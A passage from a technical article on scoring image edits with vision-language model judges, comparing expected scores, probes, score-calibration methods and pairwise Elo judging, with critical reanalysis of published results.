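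The experiment covered ten open models and 6,000 pairs of captions for photographs, paintings, sketches and other pictures. With the default model, LLaVA-Next-72B, the written decimals matched people's choices on 61.6% of pairs, the uncorrected expected scores on 82.5% and the corrected ones on 83.6%. Across all ten models, switching from written decimals to expected scores raised agreement by 7 to 26 percentage points, and the correction raised it by up to 4 more.

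The probabilities must contain information about quality that the written decimal loses, because tie-breaking alone can't explain the default model's gain. Even if ties counted as errors and every error was a tie, breaking them at random would have raised accuracy from 61.6% to only 80.8%.

The bell curve is harder to justify. Inoue and colleagues argue that human scores follow one because of the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to averages of many ratings, and individual ratings can cluster around two different scores. The curve is also centred on the judge's own score. If the judge gives 0.7 to a caption that people would give 0.4, the corrected score stays near 0.7. Inoue and colleagues' tests measure only ranking, so they would not detect this error.

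### A direct test on image edits

In *UniWorld-V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of getting a score from a vision-language model to use as a reward for training image editors. They collected 800 edits from 200 combinations of image and instruction, and people chose the better edit in each pair. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choices.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
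|---|---|
| Written whole number | 60.82% |
| Written whole number after reasoning | 62.37% |
| Expected score, 0–5 | 74.74% |
| Expected score after reasoning | 63.40% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the edit succeeded | 67.01% |
| UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images | 65.46% |

All six percentages are consistent with a test of 194 pairs. If that was the test size, the expected score was right on 145 pairs and the written number on 118. The 27-pair gain is statistically significant no matter how many individual verdicts changed, but the 95% interval around 74.74% still extends about six points in each direction.

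It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better judgment. Whole-number ratings on such a short scale must often tie. If ties count as errors, breaking 54 of them at random would produce the same gain on average. Those 54 ties would be 28% of the pairs, which is plausible given that Qwen3-VL 8B gave equal scores to both edits in 23.5% of pairs on a longer scale.

The expected score lost most of its advantage when the judge reasoned before scoring. The researchers suggest that the model relies too much on its own explanation and gives less weight to the images. Another possible reason is that an explanation usually points to one score, so the model gives that score nearly all the probability and the expected score is almost a whole number. This would fit with EditScore, where reasoning first made the written scores more accurate. Developers who want expected scores should therefore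 test the judge with and without reasoning.

*UniWorld-V2* also describes the expected score as better calibrated to people's absolute scale, because its distribution looks most like that of human scores. But the two distributions can match even if the judge gives high scores to the wrong edits. The paper doesn't report the average difference between the judge's score and the human rating of the same edit, which would measure the offset.

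Fractional scores can also produce illusory advantages in training. If every attempt at "change the car to red" succeeds, for example, the expected scores may all be above 0.95 on a 0–1 scale, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the accidental differences between them. The researchers therefore dropped groups of attempts with an average above 0.9 and very little spread. This raised the trained editor's score on GEdit-Bench only from 7.74 to 7.76, so it may not have mattered much.

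### Probabilities and probes in text judges

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, distinguished better judgment from tie-breaking, though only for text. They first measured how unstable written ratings are by having twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Only 70% to 80% of the steadiest judges' ratings matched the most common rating for that response, and 40% to 50% of the least steady judges' ratings did.

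When the judges rated a preferred and a rejected response separately, they gave both the same score in 43% to 69% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and in 23% to 48% on a 1–10 scale.

The researchers then compared written ratings with three alternatives: the expected score, the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked if the response is good, and a linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts quality from the numbers inside the model just before it writes its rating. They trained the probes on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of preference pairs. The researchers broke ties between written ratings at random, so tie-breaking can't account for the gains.

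| Judge | Written, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Using the expected score added four to six percentage points for the first three judges. It also helped them rank 22 responses to the same prompt. For Llama, the Spearman correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

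However, it did not bring these judges' ratings closer to the reference ratings from people and GPT-4. The average Pearson correlation barely changed (0.59 before and after for Phi-4, 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama, and 0.63 to 0.64 for Selene). Girrbach and colleagues write that calibration is effectively solved because anyone can shift and stretch fractional scores without changing their order. Whole-number scores can be shifted and stretched in the same way, and in both cases choosing how far to shift them requires human ratings.

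The method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which did not follow the new prompts. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's poor result to badly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0. If the calculation uses only the next token's probabilities, it counts the probability of 10 as that of 1. A response with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 10 would get 5.2 instead of 8.8. This would explain why Qwen3 did well with "yes" probabilities. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids the problem, while EditScore's 0–25 scale would require the probabilities of whole sequences of digits.

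Probes can predict human ratings better than a model's output probabilities do. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 photographs that people had rated for quality. On other photographs from the same collection, probes on the last layer of three Qwen3.5 models reached Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with human ratings. Scores based on the models' logits for "good" and "poor" reached 0.62 to 0.80. Those scores gave more weight to vivid colours and less to sharpness than the human ratings did.

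An expected score comes from the same final step of the model as its answer, so it could have the same bias. The probes had only a limited advantage over the answers, and were no better on a set of artificially distorted images.

A probe also needs access to the model's internals. A probe trained on human ratings can match their level as well as their order, which an expected score can't do. Girrbach and colleagues trained their probes only on preferences, so the probes' scores aren't tied to the level of human ratings. Chen and colleagues built a similar step into ADIEE, a judge for image edits. The judge produces a special marker, and a small network converts the marker's internal representation into a number.

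### Averaging several passes

EditScore generates its reasons and score from scratch on each pass, and Luo and colleagues average the scores. The table shows overall accuracy on EditReward-Bench and how many edits four Nvidia H100 chips can score per second.

| Judge | Passes | Accuracy | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 1 | 0.659 | 37.8 |
| EditScore-7B | 2 | 0.714 | 26.3 |
| EditScore-7B | 4 | 0.727 | 16.2 |
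| EditScore-32B | 1 | 0.680 | 9.5 |
| EditScore-72B | 1 | 0.703 | 3.9 |
| EditScore-72B | 4 | 0.763 | 1.6 |

Four passes of the small model were more accurate than one pass of the largest, and about four times as fast. They take only 2.3 times as long as one pass of the small model because it processes the pictures and instructions once and reuses the result.

The second pass brought most of the improvement, probably in part because half points already break many ties.

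Averaging reduces random error but leaves the offset alone. If a judge has an offset b and independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error after K passes is

b² + σ²/K

If a judge's ratings have a constant offset of one point and independent noise with σ = 1, averaging four passes reduces the expected squared error from 2 to 1.25. More passes cannot bring it below 1, because averaging does not remove the offset.

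### Written decimals

Asking for a decimal rating is the easiest method because it only requires changing the prompt. But a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 with one decimal place is no finer than a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, since both have 11 values.

*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to compare two text answers shown together and give each a float score from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25, which allows 37 values. The prompt forbids ties, so GPT-4o has to score the answers differently even if it finds no difference between them. The paper uses the scores only to count wins, so it doesn't test whether a 7.25 means anything different from a 7.5.

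No published study appears to compare written decimals with whole numbers for judging image edits. *UniWorld-V2* tested written whole numbers and expected scores, but not written decimals. The closest evidence comes from a study of captions, in which written decimals produced much worse rankings than expected scores from the same models. When scores were calculated from the model's probabilities, the scale in the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which was 83.6% for 0.0–1.0, 83.5% for 0–9 and 83.6% for 1–5.

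A test of float-valued ratings on image edits would need to repeat each query. If a judge gives an edit 4.3 and then gives the same edit 3.9, its decimals are mostly noise. The test would also need to count how many different values the judge uses, since Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two values when it was allowed to give half points.

### When the probabilities say little

An expected score is useful only if the judge spreads its probability over several scores. When Kumar and colleagues had judges rate answers to questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a single score a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases, Phi-4 in 43%, and LLaVA-Critic in 26%. In those cases, the expected score on a 1–5 scale is less than 0.04 points from a whole number.

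Such tiny fractions can still break ties, which may be enough for picking the best of several edits. They may also contain real information, since the predictor behind Gemini's relatively narrow prediction intervals used the logarithms of these probabilities. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 have almost the same effect on an expected score, but their natural logarithms differ by 4.6. Using that information requires fitting a predictor to human ratings.

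Many commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none. A developer is then limited to asking the judge for decimal scores or averaging several calls. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.99 to one score and writes no reasons, about 99 of 100 calls return that score, so averaging adds almost nothing. A judge that writes its reasons first may give different reasons on each call and reach different scores, even if each set of reasons leads it to assign nearly all the probability to one score.

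## Correcting scores after the judge has given them

Finer scores can separate edits that would otherwise tie, but reliably removing an offset requires human ratings. A developer collects these ratings for a small set of edits, fits a function that estimates them from the judge's scores, and applies it to every new score without changing the judge.

In the earlier four-edit example, the best-fitting line was judge = 6.25 + 0.425 × human. Solving for the human rating gives

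corrected score = (judge − 6.25) / 0.425

| Edit | People | Judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4.1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | 9.5 | 7.6 |

The average error falls from 3.375 points to zero, and a pass mark of 7 now keeps only D, as people would. The order stays the same because the function is strictly increasing. A fair test would need new edits because the line was fitted to these four.

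No correction can separate edits that the judge has scored equally. If the judge gives a 10 to three edits that people rate 7, 8 and 9, the best corrected score for all three is 8, which gets the average right but leaves two edits a point off. Anything that breaks ties, such as an expected score, has to come before the correction.

### Three possible lines

The line above inverts the judge's response to quality. A developer could instead give the corrected scores the same average and standard deviation as the human ratings, or fit the line that best predicts a human rating from a judge's score. All three lines pass through the point given by the average judge score and the average human rating, but their slopes differ. In this table, r is the correlation between judge scores and human ratings, and sₕ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of the human ratings and judge scores. The last two columns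 give the mean squared error as a multiple of the variance of the human ratings.

| Line | Slope | Error | Error if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards | sₕ / (r·sⱼ) | 1/r² − 1 | 15 |
| Same average and spread | sₕ / sⱼ | 2(1 − r) | 1.5 |
| Best prediction | r·sₕ / sⱼ | 1 − r² | 0.94 |

In the four-edit example r is 0.99, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a lot at 0.25, the correlation that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini on image edits. Ignoring the judge and predicting the average human rating for every edit gives an error of 1. The best prediction lowers that error by only 6%, so correction can't make up for scores that are only weakly related to quality. It also puts nearly every edit close to the average, so a pass mark well above the average would reject almost everything. A developer can add a prediction interval, as Kumar and colleagues did, to show how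 much error remains for a single edit.

The line that best predicts a single edit's human score from the judge's score can understate differences between editors. Suppose a new editor's results are, on average, one point better than the edits in the calibration set. If the correlation r between judge and human scores is 0.5, and the judge responds to the new editor as it did to the old ones, this line gives an average improvement of r², or a quarter of a point. Inverting the line that predicts the judge's scores from human scores gives the full point. This method makes large errors on single edits, but they mostly cancel in an average over many.

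### Corrections tested on images

*TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) corrects a judge of image edits by matching the average and variance of its scores to those of human ratings on each criterion. The judge is a Gemini model, and the human ratings cover the results of five editors on 1,315 requests. Five people rated each result from 1 to 5 for following the instruction, consistency with the source image and visual quality. An edit succeeds only if its average rating on each of the three criteria reaches a threshold, so an offset in the judge's scores would change the success rate. The judge matched human evaluations 74.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much the correction helped.

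No published study appears to compare correction methods on image edits or generated images. Slyman and colleagues worked with generated images but calibrated the judge's confidence rather than its scores. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (Gambetti and Han, 2026) corrects scores for how well long descriptions match photographs. Those scores come from models that measure image-text similarity, not from a judge that writes a verdict. Correcting the scores directly kept their close association with human judgments. Some more elaborate corrections reduced errors in slope and offset but weakened that association.

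The detailed comparisons all use text.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error, without assuming a line or any other particular shape. It starts from the average human rating at each judge score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gives equal numbers of edits a 6, 7, 8 and 9, and people's average ratings for these groups are 4, 6, 5 and 7. The average ratings for judge scores of 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so both scores become 5.5.

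The method never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. These ties make little difference when scores are fine-grained. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), which corrects measures of similarity between sentences, the new ties changed the Spearman correlation by at most 0.0007. On a scale with three or five points, merging two scores can harm the ranking more.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, fitted a separate isotonic function for each of ten text judges on each dataset, and also combined the judges into a jury. After correction, the jury's Kendall correlation with human judgments rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers were grounded in their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on the completeness of summaries.

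Correction lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation with people's scores from 0.62 to 0.54 on one set of summaries, because it changed many 5s to 4s. On one set of answers, it changed all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores to the same number, although the raw scores had a correlation of 0.32 with people's. Rounding may be part of the cause, since the researchers describe the corrected scores as whole numbers, and averages of 1.6 and 1.9 would both round to 2. Keeping the fractions would avoid such ties.

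Using a separate correction function for each dataset can also improve the ranking across datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on completeness fell within each of the three datasets, sometimes only slightly, but rose from 0.46 to 0.51 across all three combined. This is probably because the separate functions removed a different offset from each dataset, which put the scores on a common scale. A judge that inflates scores for counting edits more than for removals could benefit in the same way from a separate function for each kind of edit.

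Because isotonic regression predicts human ratings, it can shrink differences between systems, as the prediction line does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel scores to correct judges that were stricter than the experts. The correction removed the average offset and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%. The raw scores may have exaggerated the gap, but some of the narrowing could come from the method.

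### Bayesian linear correction and neural-ODE transport

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a line with a flexible curve. The line is

human = α + β × judge + noise

The Bayesian version starts from a loose assumption that α is near 0 and β is near 1, then updates both as ratings come in. It also gives a range for each corrected score. Developers with several scoring rubrics can use information from their other rubrics to help correct scores from a new one with only five rated items, although Morandi tested only one rubric.

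The curve comes from a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. It treats a score x as a point that moves along the scale between time 0 and time 1:

dx/dt = f(x, t), where x(0) is the judge's score and x(1) is the corrected score

A small neural network f sets the speed at which each score moves, and training adjusts f until the end points come close to the reference ratings. Since the speed depends only on position and time, one score can't overtake another. The exact solution is therefore strictly increasing, but unlike a straight line, it can curve.

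The experiment used GPT-4's scores for 1,700 text answers in place of human ratings. Morandi then simulated a judge's scores by adding an offset, a curve, a bonus for some wordy answers and random noise to these scores. In the results below, KL divergence measures the mismatch between the distributions of corrected and reference scores, and 0 means they are identical.

| Method | Rated items | Mean absolute error | Pearson | KL divergence |
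|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural ODE | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural ODE | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the linear correction is better with 100 rated items and the neural ODE with 1,500. But the neural ODE already had the lower absolute error at 100 items, so the linear correction led only on the shape of the distribution. That lead may be due to chance, because over 50 random draws the linear correction's average KL divergence at 100 items was 0.060, about the same as the neural ODE's 0.058 from a single draw. Repeating both methods on the same draws would show whether the lead is real.

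The neural ODE's advantage at 1,500 items is more plausible, because the made-up judge's scores follow a curve that no line can fit. A real judge's scores for image edits may curve less, or in a different way. The line barely improved after the first 100 items, with its average error over the 50 draws falling from 0.387 with 100 items to 0.384 with 1,500.

Morandi also proposes a warning when β has more than a 5% chance of being below 0.3, because correction can't fix scores that are unrelated to people's. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's would be a more direct test, since β is also low for an accurate judge that spreads its scores much more widely than people do.

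### Quantile matching

Quantile matching lines up the two distributions. If 30% of the judge's scores are 8 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 5 or lower, a judge score of 8 becomes a 5. In symbols,

corrected score = Fₕ⁻¹(Fⱼ(judge))

where Fⱼ gives the share of judge scores at or below a value, and Fₕ⁻¹ finds the human rating with the same share at or below it. In the four-edit example, this returns exactly 2, 4, 6 and 8.

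The formula does not depend on which judge score belongs to which human rating. If the judge scored edits at random, the corrected scores would still be distributed like human ratings. About the right share of edits would reach a pass mark, but they would often be the wrong edits.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested a streaming version, which updates the distributions after each rated item. It compared 17 methods on five text datasets with 1–5 ratings, using four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The next table gives median results on held-out data. The distribution gap is the average distance scores would have to move to make the two distributions match. The first row is calculated from the published percentage improvements.

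| Method | Mean absolute error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Neural ODE | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching clearly outperforms the other methods only on the distribution gap, which it is designed to minimise. The differences in absolute error are small, and the comparison may favour methods that update as ratings arrive, because their results seem to come from the best point in each run, chosen on the test data, while isotonic regression was fitted only once.

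Subasic and colleagues also applied the function to every score the judge might have given, keeping the judge's probability for each. This reduced the distribution gap to 0.24. The median Spearman correlation with people was 0.494 before and after correction.

Sunkavalli found quantile matching much less accurate than a linear correction on Portuguese school essays. With 100 human-scored essays for calibration, the root-mean-square error on a scale of 0 to 1000 was 191 points without correction, 154 with a linear correction and 178 with quantile matching. Sunkavalli attributes the 178 to overfitting, but the formulas for the three lines offer a simpler explanation. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.515, so the best prediction should have an error of 154 points. When both distributions have the same shape, quantile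 matching only matches the average and spread, which should give an error of 177 even without overfitting.

More human scores would therefore barely improve quantile matching there. By the same formula, quantile matching is more accurate than giving every edit the average rating only if the correlation is above 0.5, and published correlations for judges scoring individual image edits are often lower. It is still useful for estimating the spread of quality in a large collection, but prediction works better for deciding about one edit.

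### How many human ratings a correction needs

The first few human ratings help most. In Sunkavalli's data, subtracting the average offset reduced the error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Subasic and colleagues found that methods fitted in one go improved by only 4.3% with ten times as much data. For methods that update continuously, stopping after 200 rated items gave a median error within about 6% of the best point in the run.

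In Liu and colleagues' data on image edits, GPT-5-mini inflated scores by 0.58 points on average, and its remaining errors had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Estimating the inflation from 20 rated edits would therefore give a 95% margin of error of roughly half a point, nearly as large as the inflation. With 100 edits, the margin would be about a quarter of a point. Correcting each of six kinds of edit separately with the same precision would take 600 rated edits.

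Even a well-estimated correction may not be accurate enough for pass/fail decisions. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

### When a correction stops working

Every correction assumes that new edits resemble the rated ones. For GPT-5-mini, an offset learned only from removals would leave scores for counting edits about 0.85 points too high. Subasic and colleagues saw a similar problem with BiGGen Bench, which has different criteria for each item. No method corrected its scores as well as those for the other four datasets.

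Corrections are also unreliable outside the range of the rated edits. In the four-edit example, a new edit with a judge score of 5 would get a corrected score of −2.9. Zhang and Yang had a related problem when they fitted a line from an old Gemma model's scores to a new one's. The old model's scores for the 24 calibration items were all within two points of each other, too narrow a range to determine the slope. On other items, the line's predictions missed the new model's average by much more than the old scores did.

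A developer can avoid this by having people rate extra edits from both ends of the judge's score range. Choosing these edits by the judge's score is safer than choosing them by an existing human rating, because some human ratings are very low or high by chance. Quantile matching then needs weights to restore the natural mix of edits.

Random noise in the human ratings makes the slope of the prediction line less certain but doesn't bias it, whereas quantile matching copies the noise into the spread of the corrected scores. If raters in the VIEScore study, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.42, differ only because of random noise, the standard deviation of single ratings is about 1.5 times that of the underlying quality. Averaging several ratings per edit reduces the noise.

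If people consistently want different things, their average rating may suit none of them. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instead adjusts a text judge's scores to fit each user's past ratings, by shifting the average or matching quantiles. This assumes that new responses are about as good as the old ones. If a developer applied it separately to a much better image editor, it would erase the improvement from the scores.

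### Linking an old judge to a new one

When the judge is replaced by a new version, the developer can reuse the existing human ratings by having the new judge score the same edits and fitting a new correction. Suppose an upgraded judge gives the four edits 6, 7, 8 and 8.5, one point less than before. The old formula would turn these into −0.6, 1.8, 4.1 and 5.3. Fitting a line to the new scores gives judge = 5.25 + 0.425 × human, which turns them into 1.8, 4.1, 6.5 and 7.6 again.

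Sunkavalli tested score correction on the upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without a new correction, the same essays scored 133 points lower out of 1000 after the upgrade. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays left an average difference of −0.1 points, and 95% of such corrections would be within 13 points of the true value.

Linking old scores to new ones works less well when the new judge also ranks the items differently. Zhang and Yang fitted lines to predict new scores from old ones, using random samples of machine-learning research proposals. For a Qwen upgrade, lines fitted to 40 or more proposals typically explained over three-quarters of the average gap between versions. For the Gemma upgrade, even lines fitted to 80 proposals explained less than two-thirds of the gap in 77% of samples. For both upgrades, a line fitted to all 220 proposals explained under 8% of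 the variation in how much individual scores had changed.

A correction that only partly works may still be worthwhile for decisions at a fixed pass mark. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the mark for 33% of proposals, and an isotonic correction fitted to 48 proposals reduced this to 19%.

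## Comparing edits instead of scoring them

Instead of correcting a judge's scores, a developer can show the judge two edits of the same photo and ask which is better. This is enough if the judge ranks edits well but scores them inaccurately. A judge that would score both edits two points too high can still pick the better one, because the error is the same for both. The judge also can't compress its scores into a narrow range, since it doesn't give any.

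If a judge's separate scores already put edits in the right order, comparing the edits directly would not improve the ranking. A large gain from pairwise comparison means that the separate scores were often tied or in the wrong order, which counts against the claim that they rank edits correctly.

### Turning verdicts into Elo ratings

A verdict covers two edits, but a leaderboard needs one number for each editor. Elo ratings, which come from chess, provide it. If editors i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that i wins a comparison is

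P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

An editor with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 400 should win 91%.

Suppose editor X wins 60 of 100 comparisons with editor Y, loses 30 and ties 10. A tie counts as half a win for each, so X has 65 wins and Y has 35. The gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(65/35), or about 108 points. With more than two editors, the usual method is to find the ratings that make the full set of observed results most probable.

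Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so their overall level is arbitrary. The 16 editors that Jiang and colleagues rank in *GEditBench v2* have an average rating of 1,000, and they still would if they were all terrible. For the same reason, Qwen-Image-Edit's ratings from different sources can't be compared with one another. It has a rating of 1,010 in *GEditBench v2* and 979 for basic edits in *GenArena*, by Li and colleagues, which also lists a rating of 1,231 from LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' outputs.

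The gap between two editors can also depend on which other editors are in the pool. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats a third editor Z, and X beats Z, each 75% of the time. The formula can't fit all three results, because the first two imply that X should beat Z 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit puts X 131 points above Y, compared with 191 points if Z weren't in the pool.

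The Elo gap between two editors measures how often one beats the other, not by how much. If editor X's edits were always very slightly better than editor Y's, X would win every comparison and the gap would grow without limit.

### GenArena

Li and colleagues tested the same models as pointwise and pairwise judges on two sets of human preferences between edits. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

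| Judge | EditReward-Bench: scoring | Comparing | GenAI-Bench: scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 58.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 68.3% | 87.2% | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 53.4% | 75.0% | 66.4% | 83.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 75.0% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The three general-purpose models improved by 8 to 25 percentage points. UnifiedReward, which is trained to score images, gained one point on one set and lost almost two on the other, so the paper's statement that pairwise judging "universally outperforms" scoring is too strong.

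Qwen3-VL often gives two edits the same score, and breaking these ties at random would account for nearly half of its gain from comparing edits on EditReward-Bench. Resolving every tie correctly would have raised accuracy to only 81.8%, so the comparisons must also have corrected some pairs that the scores put in the wrong order.

This reasoning assumes that both percentages cover the same pairs. Li and colleagues normally run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the edits, and record a tie if the winners differ. They do not say how these ties count in the accuracy figures. If they excluded the ties, the 83.7% would describe an easier set of pairs.

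Landesberg reports a cleaner comparison of the two methods, though on text rather than image edits. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two directly, and ties got half credit. Comparing instead of scoring reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. Random tie-breaking can't explain this gain, because half credit is already what a random guess would earn on average.

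Li and colleagues also measured self-consistency by running Qwen3-VL 8B five times on each pair. They turned its scores into verdicts (first edit, second edit or tie) and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, treating the five runs as five raters. On EditReward-Bench, alpha was 0.575 for scoring and 0.709 for comparing. Comparing also raised alpha by 0.13 to 0.14 on the three other datasets. However, this version of alpha penalizes a change from a tie to a narrow win as much as a complete reversal. Whole-number scores often move in and out of ties, which lowers the alpha for scoring.

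### Agreement with human leaderboards

In *GenArena*'s best-known result, Elo ratings of seven editors had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with LMArena's ranking, compared with 0.36 for pointwise scores. Nano Banana ranked first on LMArena and by Elo rating, but fourth by pointwise score.

The two methods used different judges. Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons, and GPT-4.1 gave the pointwise scores. Four of those scores came from the technical report on Qwen-Image, one from *UniWorld-V2*, one from a paper on a model called WeMMU, and one from a run by Li and colleagues. The settings for the editors or the judge may have differed between these sources, which would reorder the scores for reasons unrelated to pointwise judging.

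For only the four editors whose scores come from the Qwen-Image report, the recalculated correlation with LMArena is 0.80 for the pointwise scores and 0.60 for the Elo ratings. Four editors are far too few to show that scoring is better. The full set of seven is also too small to show that it is much worse, since a rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.36 runs from −0.5 to 0.9. The accuracy figures for individual pairs are much better evidence for comparing edits.

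Larger Elo leaderboards also agree with human votes. *GenArena*'s main leaderboard, judged by Qwen3-VL 32B, has a correlation of 0.87 with LMArena on basic edits across 11 editors. The correlation is 0.80 for edits that require reasoning and 0.50 for pictures composed from several references. Li and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to LMArena's simpler requests. They give no pointwise scores for this larger set, so these results can't show whether pairwise comparison is better than pointwise scoring.

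### GEditBench v2

Jiang and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts agreed with people better than scores did, for all four models and on all three criteria: instruction following, visual quality and consistency with the source image. They also argue that comparing edits helps avoid a ceiling effect. A judge trained to give absolute scores may give similar scores to all edits better than those in its training data, but it may still be able to tell which of two is better. They did not test this argument separately.

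PVC-Judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, judges consistency by comparing how well two edits preserve everything the instruction didn't mention. It agreed with experts on 81.8% of the 3,506 pairs they labelled. On the same comparison task, GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 76.9% and Gemini 3 Pro on 87.1%. The test may favour PVC-Judge, because seven of the eight editing models that produced the test images also produced its training images.

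A trained pointwise judge can sometimes do about as well as a model that compares edits. On the consistency pairs in EditReward-Bench, the scoring model EditReward reached 78.3%. GPT-5.1 reached 78.7% by comparing, and Qwen3-VL 8B, the base model for PVC-Judge, reached 72.3%.

The overall Elo ratings of the 16 editors had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with a leaderboard of human votes run by Artificial Analysis. Most of that agreement comes from instruction following, which GPT-4o judged. The correlations calculated from the published ratings are 0.98 for instruction following alone, 0.69 for visual quality and 0.12 for consistency. GPT Image 1.5, which ranked first in the human votes, came second to last on consistency.

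People who vote for the better edit may care less about small unrequested changes, so the 0.12 doesn't mean that PVC-Judge is wrong. But an editor can also win on consistency by changing very little. GLM-Image had the highest consistency rating and the lowest rating for instruction following. Jiang and colleagues call this an "under-editing" trap. VIEScore avoids it by multiplying the scores for its criteria. *GEditBench v2* pools the comparisons from all three criteria, so an editor still gets credit for leaving the photo unchanged.

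### Several candidates in one call

*EditAgent* (2026) describes a system that makes several attempts at an edit with different tools and has a judge choose among them in a single call. Xu, Wang and colleagues first tested this listwise judging on the overall-quality pairs in EditReward-Bench, with two edits per call. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 85.2% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 72.1% to 85.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 73.8% to 86.1% for Gemma-4-31B. All three beat the largest EditScore model, even when that model's four passes were averaged.

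The pointwise judges had to give whole-number scores, and ties counted as errors. The listwise judges had to rank the edits, which ruled out ties, and their prompt used a different rubric. The gain of 12 to 14 points therefore combines the effects of seeing both edits, ruling out ties and changing the rubric.

The gain was much smaller on their own benchmark. Professional retouchers marked every usable edit in 600 sets of two to four candidates, covering 30 kinds of edit. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B's first choice was usable in the 515 sets used for the test. A random choice would be usable 59.3% of the time overall.

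| Kind of edit | One at a time | Together | Together, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and effects | 84.4% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Content | 81.7% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| Scene | 67.5% | 72.0% | 81.9% |
| Brightness and colour | 54.2% | 47.2% | 64.4% |
| Geometry | 66.4% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Sharpening and restoration | 65.0% | 36.8% | 80.3% |
| All | 71.6% | 73.6% | 81.3% |

Here the pointwise judge ranked candidates by the probability it gave to a "pass" verdict, which rarely produces ties, and credit was split when candidates tied. Showing the judge the candidates together added only two points. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the larger gain on EditReward-Bench came from ties. A test of whether comparison is worth the extra effort should therefore use expected scores as the baseline rather than whole-number scores.

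Comparing edits made the judge less accurate when the correct result looks almost like the source. A properly sharpened photo differs little from the original, and a judge comparing it with a more heavily altered version may rank the bigger change higher. Xu and colleagues fixed this by also giving the judge close-ups of the edited region, a map of what had changed, and measurements such as brightness. This added nearly eight points overall, about four times the gain from showing the candidates together.

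### Which edit comes first

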